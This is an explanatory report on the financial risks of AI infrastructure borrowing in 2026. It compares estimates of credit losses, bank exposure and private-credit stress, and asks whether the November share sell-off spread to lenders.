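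Lichtenberg compares this to Citigroup, which in December 2007 took back $49 billion of assets from vehicles it kept off its balance sheet. Those vehicles relied on short-term loans, and when lenders stopped renewing those loans, Citigroup had to act quickly. A hyperscaler with a 20-year lease would have much more time. The main similarity is how hard it is for outsiders to see who would bear the losses.

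Both central banks were more worried about these hidden links than about the total. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. A single company can finance a project, supply it and buy its services, so even a careful investor may not know who will lose money if the project fails. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) said circular financing also made it hard to judge real demand. The ECB warned that losses could reach banks through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders, even if their direct investments in AI were not large.

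AI borrowing could also affect people outside the industry by making other loans more expensive. The Bank of England thinks the boom may be helping to push up interest rates around the world. ECB president Christine Lagarde was less concerned. In a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November, she wrote that large bond sales had raised hyperscalers' own borrowing costs, but had only small and temporary effects on similar companies and no significant effect on government bond yields (Lagarde, 2026).

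The two views are compatible. Lagarde's evidence mostly concerns what happened when hyperscalers sold bonds in euros, while the Bank of England was considering global demand for investment funds. A single bond sale may barely move interest rates, but several years of sales could move them noticeably. Lagarde also expects AI companies to borrow much more, and says the effect on European interest rates is uncertain.

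## What the loss estimates count

Estimates of the losses from an AI crash range from tens of billions of dollars to more than $10 trillion, mainly because the largest count falls in share prices and the smallest count loans that borrowers do not repay.

The Financial Times set out a scenario of $200 billion in losses. The figure probably refers to credit losses, because it would be a large amount for lenders to lose but a small fall in share values. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than 12 times as much on 5 November alone. The total does not show which debts would default, over how many years, or who would bear the loss, so any comparison with other estimates depends on assumptions about these.

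Stefan Hepp's $200 billion estimate measures the private credit already lent for AI infrastructure and is separate from the $200 billion in the scenario. Lenders would lose the full amount they lent only if every borrower defaulted and the chips, buildings and contracts behind the loans turned out to be worthless.

### How to estimate a credit loss

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

credit loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share not recovered

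Suppose lenders have lent $50 billion to data-centre developers, and developers who owe 20% of it, or $10 billion, default. The lenders sell those developers' data centres and recover 60% of that debt, or $6 billion. They lose the other $4 billion, which is 8% of the total they lent (20% × 40%).

Defaults and recoveries usually worsen together, because a slump that ruins developers also lowers the price of their data centres. If the share of loans in default doubled to 40% and lenders recovered only 30% of the money owed on them, they would lose $14 billion, three and a half times the earlier figure.

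Market prices offer a rough check on the default rate. Investors can buy insurance against a company's default, and *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) reports that in November it cost about 12% of the insured debt per year for CoreWeave. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price would imply a 20% chance of default each year (12% ÷ 60%), or about 49% over three years. For Oracle, the insurance cost about 3%, which on the same assumption implies a 5% chance each year, or about 14% over three years. The true chances are probably lower, because insurance sellers charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect.

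### Hepp's stress test

Hepp tested what would happen if lenders suddenly decided that AI borrowers were much riskier. He estimated that AI-linked shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion and lenders would lose $60 billion to $140 billion. Lenders would therefore lose at most about $1 for every $100 that shareholders lost on paper. He calls the share figure an illustration and does not claim that shares are overvalued by that amount or that a crash is likely.

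The credit losses are much smaller because a fall in share prices does not by itself stop companies from paying their debts. Hepp expects the strongest companies to pay higher interest rates but not to default. Loans secured on shares or chips could run into trouble soon after prices fell. A data-centre loan might fail only later, when the tenant weakened or the loan came due.

The five types of debt he measured add up to about $1,065 billion. His worst-case loss of $140 billion is 13% of that total, and his mildest is under 6%. If the Financial Times scenario covers the same kind of debt, its $200 billion loss would be 19%.

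Most of the lenders would lose a larger share of their money than these percentages. About $520 billion of the total is hyperscalers' bonds, on which Hepp expects few losses. If those bonds lost nothing, the $140 billion loss would be 26% of the remaining $545 billion, and a $200 billion loss would be 37%.

The table uses invented default and recovery rates to show what a loss within Hepp's range could involve.

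| Type of debt | Amount | Share that defaults | Share not recovered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' bonds | $520 billion | 1% | 50% | $2.6 billion |
| Data centres and other projects | $250 billion | 25% | 40% | $25.0 billion |
| Private credit | $200 billion | 35% | 50% | $35.0 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | 20% | 40% | $4.8 billion |
| Specialist cloud companies' secured loans | $35 billion | 50% | 70% | $12.3 billion |
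| Total | $1,065 billion | | | about $80 billion |

These default rates are already harsh. In 2009, the worst year of the last crisis, roughly a tenth of companies rated below investment grade defaulted. Doubling every default rate except the hyperscalers' would raise the total loss to about $157 billion. The total would reach $200 billion only if a hyperscaler defaulted too. If one of the five owed a fifth of the hyperscalers' bonds and its bondholders lost half their money, they would lose $52 billion and the total would be about $206 billion.

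A $200 billion credit loss would therefore be extreme for the debt in Hepp's total, but that total may be too low and will soon be out of date. According to 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the Federal Reserve's November report, the Fed estimated that borrowers owed more than $1.1 trillion in publicly traded AI debt alone in October. Adding Hepp's $200 billion of private credit brings the total to at least $1.3 trillion, and a 13% loss on that would be about $170 billion.

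The debt is also growing quickly. Furman notes that new borrowing paid for about 9% of the five biggest AI spenders' investment in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. TS Lombard expects AI companies to issue another $700 billion of bonds in 2027. If the total reached $1.8 trillion by 2028, lenders could lose $200 billion at a loss rate of 11%, which is within Hepp's range.

TS Lombard's estimate is consistent with this arithmetic. In its 2028 scenario, investors would lose $20 trillion and credit losses would reach $125 billion to $190 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. Those credit losses are 12% to 18% of the debt Hepp counted, but 7% to 11% of $1.8 trillion. The firm may therefore expect a milder wave of defaults than Hepp's worst case, even though its dollar figures are higher.

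### Who would bear Hepp's losses

Hepp expects private credit funds and funds that specialise in AI infrastructure to take the first losses. Pension plans and university endowments supply much of these funds' money, so they would bear a large part of the losses. Insurers owned by private equity firms would bear some too, and investors in business development companies, which are funds that lend mostly to smaller companies, would bear a smaller share.

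A pension plan's loss in one of these funds is part of the fund's loss and does not add to it. If a fund loses $1 billion and a pension plan owns 10% of the fund, the plan bears $100 million of that $1 billion.

For most pension plans, shares are still the bigger danger. If US state and local pension funds bore half the losses in Hepp's worst case, they would lose $70 billion, or 1.1% of their $6.42 trillion in assets. They would lose about 5% if their AI-related holdings halved in value.

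Banks and traditional insurers more often hold senior debt, which borrowers must repay first. Their permanent losses would probably be smaller, but the market value of their holdings could still fall a lot.

Credit losses would also take longer to appear than share losses. Private loans rarely trade, and funds revalue them only occasionally. A fund can give a struggling borrower two more years to pay without telling the public. Hepp therefore expects a series of refinancing problems, delayed projects and lower fund valuations rather than a sudden collapse. If lenders lost $140 billion evenly over four years, they would lose $35 billion a year, which they could replace from profits much more easily than $140 billion lost in a month. But slow reporting makes it harder for investors and regulators to see how large the losses have become.

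### How much large banks have at stake

The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured how much banks with at least $100 billion in assets had lent to businesses in three industries close to AI: software, semiconductors and energy. In late 2025 those businesses owed the banks about $150 billion of the up to $450 billion the banks had committed to lend them.

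The average large bank had outstanding loans equal to 9% of its tier 1 capital, the core funds (mainly common stock and reserves) that absorb its losses. Its total commitments equalled 25% of that capital. The larger figure matters because companies in trouble often borrow everything their bank has promised before they default.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of tier 1 capital, has lent $9 billion to these industries and has promised them another $16 billion. If the borrowers draw the full $25 billion, 20% of it defaults and the bank recovers 60% of the defaulted amount, the bank loses $2 billion, or 2% of its capital. It would lose 25% of its capital only if every borrower drew the full amount and repaid nothing.

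The weakest borrowers are mostly software companies. About $50 billion of the $191 billion committed to software companies was for those rated B or below, which means a serious risk of default. Energy and semiconductor companies with such ratings accounted for only $15 billion of a further $275 billion. If all these weak borrowers drew their full credit, borrowers owing half of the total defaulted, and the banks lost 60% of the defaulted loans, the banks would lose about $20 billion.

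Commitments to energy and semiconductor companies averaged 16% of tier 1 capital but exceeded 20% at about a third of the banks. In a slump, those loans could go bad along with the software loans. If software companies stopped spending on AI, chipmakers would lose orders and power companies could be left with plants they did not need.

The Chicago Fed figures partly overstate AI lending because they cover whole industries, including power companies and software firms that have little to do with AI. They also partly understate it because they leave out loans to private credit funds and other non-bank lenders, which may have lent the money on to data centres. The 9% and 25% also exclude property loans for data centres, which the Chicago Fed could not measure well but did not consider large relative to capital.

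A newer and broader figure is more than twice as large. The Federal Reserve's November report found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). This figure includes large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing AI. It covers more kinds of borrower than the earlier figure, so the difference does not show that banks doubled their AI lending within a year.

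The nearly $1 trillion is an amount at risk, and some of it is owed by very safe companies. If a tenth of it defaulted and banks recovered half of that, they would lose about $50 billion.

### The ECB's test of private credit

The European Central Bank simulated a severe shock to private credit around the world. Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reported the results in May 2026:

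| Euro-area institutions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Banks | At most 1.3% of their equity |
| Insurers | About 4% of their total assets |
| Pension funds | 5% to 6% of their total assets |

The banks' loss is a percentage of their equity, which is much smaller than their assets. A bank with €7 of equity for every €100 of assets would lose 1.3% of that €7, or 9 cents, while an insurer would lose about €4 per €100 of assets. The banks would lose so little because their loans to private credit funds are fairly small and the funds must repay those loans before fund investors get anything.

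The ECB found that direct losses on private credit would be limited. Most of the insurers' and pension funds' losses would come from shares, high-yield bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies, which the ECB assumed would also fall in price. Much of the 4% to 6% is therefore a paper loss, which they could recover if prices rose again.

These losses would affect each institution differently. If an insurer has €10 of its own money for every €100 of assets, a €4 loss could use up 40% of that money, although customers bear some investment losses under many policies. A loss at a pension fund would widen the fund's shortfall if it had promised fixed benefits, and would otherwise reduce members' savings.

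The test covers private credit in general, including loans to software companies that AI might put out of business, and does not estimate the losses from a fall in AI demand. The Financial Times reported that the ECB saw AI as a growing danger within private credit, one that would become more serious if funds lent much more to AI companies and data centres and the expected income did not come in.

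### Gartner's estimate of spending at risk

Gartner (2026) estimated in October that more than $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. A company records an impairment when it lowers the value of something on its books because it no longer expects to earn that much from it.

Suppose a company built a data centre for $10 billion and now expects to earn only $6 billion from it. The company must reduce both the data centre's recorded value and its own reported profit by $4 billion. No cash leaves the company at this point, because it spent the money when it built the data centre. If it borrowed $5 billion for the project, the data centre is still worth more than the loan, but if it borrowed $9 billion, lenders could lose $3 billion unless the company had other income or someone had guaranteed the debt.

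Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* that AI providers are likely to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. The $3.5 trillion or more at risk would be about half of that spending.

Gartner estimates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to pay for their announced investment, cover their financing costs and earn a 12% return on their capital. They will receive at most $3.6 trillion, according to Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.

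A data centre can miss that 12% target and still repay its lenders. Suppose one costs $10 billion, half of it borrowed at 6%, and earns $500 million a year after allowing for wear on its equipment. Its return is 5%, and it would need to earn $1.2 billion a year to reach 12%, but the $500 million covers the $300 million of annual interest.

The estimate also assumes that AI providers keep investing at their current pace. If a crash stopped construction in 2027, providers would avoid writing down much of the $6 trillion because they would never have spent it. But the halt could increase the credit losses Hepp describes, because borrowers who relied on continued expansion would struggle to refinance.

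### The estimates side by side

| Source | Amount | What it counts | Who would bear losses first | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepp | $10–14 trillion | Paper losses on shares | Shareholders | Investors see AI debt as much riskier |
| Hepp | $60–140 billion | Credit losses | Private credit and AI infrastructure funds | The same |
| TS Lombard | $125–190 billion | Credit losses | Lenders to weaker AI companies | The boom ends in early 2028 |
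| Financial Times scenario | $200 billion | Probably credit losses | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chicago Fed | 9% of tier 1 capital lent, 25% committed | Amount at risk | Large US banks | No assumption about defaults |
| Federal Reserve | Nearly $1 trillion | Amount at risk | Largest US banks | No assumption about defaults |
| ECB | See the table above | Credit and paper losses | Euro-area banks, insurers and pension funds | Severe shock to private credit, with falls in other markets |
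| Gartner | More than $3.5 trillion | Spending that owners may write down | Owners of AI infrastructure | Investment continues at its current pace |

Only the credit-loss figures from Hepp, TS Lombard and probably the Financial Times are directly comparable, and even these may cover different debts and dates. A bad loan to one data centre could be counted in almost every row, so adding the rows would make no sense.

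### Comparison with bank capital and the losses of 2007 to 2010

By the Chicago Fed's figures, large US banks have roughly $1.7 trillion to $1.8 trillion of tier 1 capital. The lower estimate is based on $150 billion of loans being 9% of that capital, and the higher on $450 billion of commitments being 25%. Both are approximate because the percentages are averages across banks of very different sizes.

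A $200 billion credit loss would use up 11% or 12% of that capital if these banks bore all of it. They would bear much less in practice, because so many of the lenders are funds and insurers. The loans that equal 9% of the average bank's capital also equal about 0.8% of its assets, which implies that it has roughly $9 of core capital for every $100 of assets, compared with about $3 at Lehman Brothers.

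Regulators usually compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* divides a bank's common equity tier 1 capital, the strictest measure of its own money, by its risk-weighted assets. A government bond might count for nothing and an ordinary company loan for its full value, so a bank with many government bonds looks stronger on this measure than on the simpler, unweighted one.

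That difference matters in late 2026. 第一财经 reports that banks' regulatory capital was close to a record, but that they also had large paper losses on fixed-rate bonds and loans. These losses grow when long-term interest rates rise. A bank that had to sell those assets quickly would have less capital than it had reported.

Bank losses were far larger in the last crisis. In April 2010 the International Monetary Fund estimated that banks worldwide would write down about $2.3 trillion from 2007 to 2010. US banks accounted for about $885 billion of that, or about 6% of annual US GDP at the time. A $200 billion loss would be about 0.6% of US GDP in 2026, a tenth of that share.

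The comparison is imperfect because the IMF's figures are broader than the AI estimates in one way and narrower in another. They include falls in the market price of securities, some of which later recovered, so they are higher than credit losses alone. But they cover only banks, while the AI estimates cover all lenders. The IMF also made its estimate near the end of the crisis, after the recession had caused many defaults. The AI estimates predate any crisis and might miss most of the damage one would cause.

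### Why the size of the loss does not settle the question

Early estimates of subprime mortgage losses also looked too small to cause a financial crisis. In July 2007, Ben Bernanke told Congress that estimates of the credit losses ranged from $50 billion to $100 billion. The upper figure was about 0.7% of US GDP, a slightly larger share than $200 billion is today.

An even smaller loss alarmed regulators in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost less than $5 billion. The fund had borrowed more than $100 billion and traded with many of the world's largest banks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded a group of banks to rescue it because its sudden failure might have forced them all to sell at once. The dot-com crash caused far larger losses but no financial crisis.

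A loss does more damage when the lender has borrowed heavily. If two lenders each have $100 billion of their own money, lose $10 billion of it and then shrink until their debt is no larger relative to their own money than before, the one that borrowed more has to shrink more.

| | Lender with little debt | Lender with a lot of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Assets per $1 of its own money | $2 | $30 |
| Assets before the loss | $200 billion | $3,000 billion |
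| Assets after the loss | $190 billion | $2,990 billion |
| Assets it can now support | $180 billion | $2,700 billion |
| Assets it must sell or loans it must not renew | $10 billion | $290 billion |

The same $10 billion loss removes 29 times as much credit in the second case. Furman uses similar figures to explain why he does not expect an AI crash to resemble 2008. The firms that held the riskiest mortgage investments had assets worth 30 to 40 times their equity, or more. Business development companies, which make many private credit loans, have about $1 of debt for each $1 of equity.

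The firms in 2008 had also financed long-term investments with overnight loans, so they had to sell as soon as their lenders became nervous. Private credit funds mostly borrow for longer. The ECB made the same distinction when it compared US private credit with the subprime mortgage market before 2008. Private credit had reached $1.4 trillion by the end of 2024, about 5% of US GDP, while the subprime market was $1.5 trillion, about 10% of GDP at the time.

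Furman also argues that lenders are safer when they are worried. Before 2008, many investors knew that house prices were high, but they treated top-rated mortgage securities as completely safe and used them as collateral for overnight loans. When those securities lost value, lenders stopped making the overnight loans. Today's lenders to weak AI companies charge high interest rates because they know they may not be repaid, so a default would surprise them less.

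This is a good reason to expect fewer forced sales, but high interest rates protect lenders as a group only if borrowers can pay them, and a worried lender may refuse to replace a loan that falls due. The argument also barely applies to the debts that investors do consider safe, such as the A+ bonds for Meta's Hyperion data centre or the notes that Broadcom has promised to support. If there is a mistake like the one of 2007, it is more likely to be in these debts than in CoreWeave's bonds. Furman thinks a serious hidden problem would probably appear in the financial system, and says he cannot model that risk as he modelled consumer spending.

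Speakers at a financial conference in Shanghai in October disagreed about how much the strength of banks reduces the risk of a systemic crisis. Former US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin thought such a crisis very unlikely, according to 凤凰网's *全球AI投资热背后风险多大？* (2026). He said that large banks with plenty of capital were making most of the loans to AI companies, and that weaker regional banks were not involved. He thought some individual non-bank lenders might get into trouble.

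Claudio Irigoyen, Bank of America's chief global economist, was more worried about hidden risks. In his view, Lehman's failure did so much harm because banks had not understood how much the major institutions owed one another. He thought a similar problem was most likely to arise in private credit, partly because investors considered it too small to matter.

Klaas Knot, the former head of the Dutch central bank, said that private credit funds get about 30% of their money from banks. The other 70% would absorb losses before the banks lost anything, which supports Rubin's view. But banks might stop lending to the funds long before losses reached them, and the funds would then have less to lend. Rubin's argument therefore gives strong reason to expect that large banks would survive, but less reason to expect that businesses which depend on private credit could still borrow.

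## Whether the November fall spread to lenders

Between October and early December 2026, AI companies had to pay more to borrow, and the weakest had to pay much more. Most other companies could still borrow for only slightly more than before. Much of the trouble in AI debt began before share prices plunged on 5 November, so the plunge cannot have caused all of it.

### What contagion would look like

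Contagion is the spread of losses, or of a loss of funding, from one institution or market to others. If the fall in AI shares had caused it, five signs should have appeared:

- Lenders would demand much more interest from companies in general. The usual measure is the spread, the gap between the yields on corporate and government bonds. For junk bonds, which have ratings below investment grade, the long-term average is 5.19 percentage points, according to YCharts' *US High Yield Master II Option-Adjusted Spread*. It reached almost 11 points in March 2020 and more than 20 in December 2008.
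- Companies would fail to sell new bonds, even at high interest rates.
- Funds and banks would sell assets at whatever price they could get, because they needed cash.
- Investors would rush to take their money out of private credit funds.
- Banks would be afraid to lend to each other. In normal times a bank pays other banks roughly a tenth of a point more for a three-month loan than the expected central bank rate. In October 2008 it paid over 3.5 points more.

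These signs are most worrying when they appear outside the AI industry. Lenders who charge CoreWeave more interest because they doubt its customers are judging one borrower, but the trouble has spread if lenders also charge more to a profitable bakery chain whose sales have not changed.

### Borrowing costs for most companies

The spread on investment-grade corporate bonds rose by only 0.11 percentage points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10%, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). The spread had been wider about three-quarters of the time since the 2008 crisis. The index fell 11.6% in total, so this comparison may not cover the whole sell-off.

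The change was small for a financially sound company. The average investment-grade bond yielded 5.91% on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026). At that rate, a company pays $59.1 million a year in interest on $1 billion of debt, and an increase of 0.11 percentage points would add $1.1 million.

The weakest companies were in much more trouble, but most of the damage came before the November sell-off. Bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk category, had a spread of more than 12 points in late November. Their spread had already widened from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67 on 13 October, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026).

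AI was only one reason for the junk bond selloff. Hedgeweek's *Credit hedge funds hit by deepening global junk bond selloff* (2026) also cites rising interest rates and high energy costs. The worry about AI was that it would disrupt the borrowers' businesses, so a fall in AI shares might even be good news for them.

The table compares the broad market with two measures of AI debt. The sources may use slightly different bond indexes, so small differences between dates mean little.

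| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade spread | 0.93 points (March high) | – | 0.89 points (4 November) |
| Junk-bond spread | 3.35 points (March high) | 3.16 points (13 October) | 3.24 points (4 November) |
| CCC spread | 9.04 points (early May) | 12.67 points (13 October) | over 12 points (27 November) |
| Yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt | 5.47% (end of June) | 8.81% (12 October) | about 12% |
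| Extra yield on data-centre bonds over their tenants' bonds | nearly 1.80 points (late September) | – | 1.46 points (10 November) |

The 4 November figures come from 凤凰网's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese account of a Goldman Sachs report. They show that credit markets were close to their weakest point of the year the day before the Nasdaq fell sharply. Goldman expected spreads to widen slightly past their March highs by early December. Even at that level, the junk-bond spread would have been well below its long-term average.

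### Borrowing costs for AI companies

CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April with an interest rate of 9.75%. By 14 October the bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price would earn 12% a year in interest and gain another 19 cents per dollar of face value if CoreWeave repaid the bonds in full, for a total yield of more than 15%.

The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt also rose. Assuming lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, the price implied a 38% chance of default within five years in June, 55% on 12 October and about 67% in November. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites an October *New York Times* report that bond investors put the chance of missed payments above 60%. CoreWeave said its customer contracts more than covered its debts.

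The high yield did not immediately raise the interest CoreWeave paid. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that about 96% of the company's debt cost around 7%, because customers with strong credit ratings backed it. But buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15% to 16%. Borrowing $1 billion at 15% instead of 7% would add $80 million a year in interest. David Royal, the chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch that "you can't refinance it at 15%".

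Oracle has a better credit rating, but lenders were nervous about its projects too. Bonds for its Michigan data centre fell from an issue price of 98.7 cents on the dollar to about 88 cents in late October, a paper loss of 11%. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that about $18 billion of bank loans for another Oracle campus had also fallen to prices that suggested stress. Oracle had sent the developer of its New Mexico site a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim that events outside its control excuse or delay its obligations, but in September it still described construction there as on track.

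SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had similar difficulties. Its subsidiary SB Energy needed $174 billion to build the data centres it had promised, mostly for OpenAI, but had not completed any. Parekh reports that SB Energy put its planned share listing on hold.

Bonds backed by data centres that hyperscalers rent did better. In late September they yielded nearly 1.80 percentage points more than the hyperscalers' own bonds, but by 10 November the gap had narrowed to 1.46 points, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). Pimco, which supplied the data, expected the gap to narrow further because construction delays would mean fewer new bonds.

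The gap could have narrowed because hyperscalers' own borrowing costs rose, rather than because lenders trusted these projects more. Hyperscalers were selling bonds at a record pace. Pimco had an interest in the optimistic view, because it still owned billions of dollars of data-centre bonds.

### Whether AI companies could still raise money

Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. Taken alone, that 80% fall looks like the start of a credit freeze. Mills also reports that banks were limiting their lending to the industry and that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had confirmed his bank was tightening credit.

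But monthly totals depend heavily on a few huge deals. If the June figure includes the $35 billion vehicle for Anthropic's chips, that deal made up nearly a third of it. Without that deal, the fall would still be 71%. Some borrowers may also have waited because interest rates had risen in late summer.

The strongest companies soon returned to the bond market. In the week before the election results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised $67 billion by selling bonds, nearly three times what all AI borrowers had raised in September. Microsoft sold more than $25 billion, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Goldman thought some companies were borrowing early because they feared that lenders might be less willing to lend later.

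A company selling new bonds usually offers slightly more interest than its existing bonds yield. In early November, AI borrowers offered about 0.18 percentage points more, compared with less than 0.07 for other companies. On $25 billion of bonds, the difference of 0.11 points costs about $28 million a year, which Microsoft can easily afford. By 27 November, the extra interest on AI bonds was 0.18 to 0.20 points, so it had barely changed during the worst of the sell-off.

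The amount of borrowing may have changed more. Goldman put AI-related debt at $687 billion in early November, and EconoTimes put AI debt issuance at $705 billion on 27 November. If both figures count the same kinds of debt, AI companies borrowed only about $18 billion in three weeks, down sharply from $67 billion in one week, though companies that had just borrowed so much had little need to borrow again.

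Smaller companies could still raise money, but with more difficulty. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, had to make large concessions to lenders in September to get financing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Firmus, an Nvidia-backed AI cloud company, shelved a share listing that would have valued it at more than $30 billion.

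At the end of November, CoreWeave was seeking another loan of $4.3 billion at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). If the benchmark were 4%, CoreWeave would pay 7.25%, about half the yield on its ordinary bonds. Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG were arranging the loan, so at least two large banks thought lenders would accept those terms.

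Anthropic's $81 billion share offering on 19 November is the clearest evidence that investors still had money to invest. It raised three and a half times the AI debt issued in September. In a general rush for cash, few investors would have put so much into one company. But the offering is weak evidence of whether lenders would lend to AI companies, because shareholders accept that they may lose their money and Anthropic was more attractive than most AI companies.

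### Who sold AI debt and why

Pimco sold about half of its Meta and Oracle data-centre bonds by late October, but this was not a fire sale. It sold at a profit, according to 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. As the main investor in both deals, Pimco had bought the bonds for less than the official issue price. It sold about $3 billion of the Meta bonds within eight months, while they traded above face value. If it had kept the $5 billion of Oracle bonds it sold, their fall from 98.7 to 88 cents on the dollar would have meant a paper loss of about $540 million.

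The sales show that Pimco, an experienced lender, had become more cautious before the November sell-off. It also declined to buy into the debt deal for Anthropic's chips or SoftBank's sale of about $11 billion in junk bonds. But it recently bought $4 billion of a SpaceX financing, so it has not stopped investing in AI.

Two European banks also tried to reduce their exposure. On 5 November news broke that the Dutch bank ING was auctioning about a dozen data-centre loans worth $500 million. Ehsan notes in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (2026) that banks usually sell such loans quietly and one at a time. ING and the French bank Société Générale together wanted to sell up to $800 million, according to 星島日報's *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026). Several of the projects had links to Oracle.

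Nobody had said that the borrowers behind ING's loans were in trouble. ING gave buyers until 19 November to bid, and a bank that urgently needed cash would not wait two weeks. The $800 million was less than 0.1% of the roughly $1 trillion that AI borrowers owed. A deep discount on the loans would be a much stronger warning than the decision to sell them.

Some hedge funds had to sell, but mostly not because of AI. Hedgeweek reported on 2 November that forced sales by funds that buy the debt of troubled companies were adding to the fall in junk bonds. One fund manager, Arini, had lost about 26% in its main fund that year. Its holdings included debt of the carmaker Aston Martin and the telecoms companies Altice International and Brightspeed.

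When Arini tried to raise cash, it received bids from two large investment firms, Pimco and Oaktree, according to Hedgeweek's *Pimco and Oaktree eye Arini debt holdings*. Buyers with cash can stop forced sales from spreading, because the seller doesn't have to accept whatever price it is offered. In the autumn of 2008, by contrast, many of the usual buyers needed cash themselves.

### The rating outlook for Meta and its data centres

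In late October S&P gave Meta a negative outlook, which also applies to its two data-centre vehicles. This means S&P may lower their ratings within about two years. It is not a downgrade, and all three could still pay their debts.

S&P was responding to Meta's off-balance-sheet commitments, not to the fall in its share price. Investors were also worried, and the cost of insuring Meta's debt reached a record in October after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would bet even more heavily on AI.

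The change spread from Meta to the two vehicles because their lenders rely on Meta's rent and guarantees. This contagion was limited and predictable from the contracts. In 2008, by contrast, lenders often did not know which banks would suffer from bad mortgages, so they avoided almost all banks.

S&P also lowered its outlook on Broadcom, again citing off-balance-sheet obligations. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips would be less safe if the company's finances weakened. Bonds linked to Broadcom had fallen to about 96 cents on the dollar by late October.

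Goldman did not expect downgrades to cut the large AI companies off from borrowing. Most have ratings high enough to fall several steps and still be investment grade. This is true of Meta and Broadcom but not of CoreWeave, which already has a junk rating.

### Private credit and bank funding

Private credit was the hardest market to judge. Goldman expected private lenders to lend to AI companies that could not borrow elsewhere, but it noted that defaults on private loans had just reached a record. That record is weak evidence that the November fall had spread to private lenders, because a company that misses a payment in October has usually been in trouble for months, and many private credit borrowers have nothing to do with AI.

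Withdrawals also take time to show up. Many funds for ordinary investors allow withdrawals only once a quarter and pay out no more than 5% of the fund's value each time. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $800 million, the fund can pay $500 million and make them wait for the rest. Investors who panicked on 20 November might not get their money until 2027. The limit protects the fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but it also means that payouts don't show how many investors want to leave.

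Bank funding showed little sign of strain. Investors bought government bonds on 5 November, instead of selling them for cash as they had in March 2020. On 4 December traders thought the Federal Reserve would very likely raise interest rates the following week. They would hardly have expected a rise if they had seen banks running out of funding, since the Fed made emergency cuts in October 2008 and March 2020.

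This indirect evidence makes a general shortage of cash unlikely, but it would not show trouble at a single bank or private credit fund.

### Effects abroad

South Korea's main share index fell so fast on the morning of 6 November that the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, according to *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (Sunny, 2026). Korean rules require this halt when the index has been down at least 8% for a minute. Memory chip makers make up so much of the index that Korean investors had the same reason to sell as American ones.

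A trading halt is meant to give investors time to think. The halt did not stop Korean companies from borrowing. The fall had spread from American to Korean shares within hours, but the losses were still on paper.

In Europe, the riskiest corporate bonds were under even more pressure than in the US. Yields on CCC bonds rose from about 16% at the start of the year to more than 21% by early November. But Hedgeweek attributes this partly to doubts about the French government's finances, and the European borrowers it names are mostly telecoms companies with large debts. The AI sell-off therefore coincided with Europe's credit problem but did not start it.

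### How much the episode can show

The November sell-off is weak evidence about a real crash, because the shock was small. The S&P 500 fell 11.6% and recovered part of that within days, whereas TS Lombard's crash scenario includes a lasting fall of about 30% and a collapse in AI investment. In November, investors still expected the five big hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion a year over the next two years, although Pimco thought they would cut or delay some of that spending.

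Most AI borrowers were therefore still receiving the rent and fees that repay their loans. A fall in share prices shows whether lenders panic, but not whether they could absorb many defaults.

Some losses from November's events could also appear much later. Pimco was worried about heavily indebted companies whose sites open late, because they still have to pay interest, rent and chip suppliers. Suppose a cloud company owes $100 million a year in interest on a data centre that should open in January 2027. If a permit delay postpones the opening by nine months, the company must pay $75 million in interest before the site earns anything. It might cover that from savings and then default in 2028.

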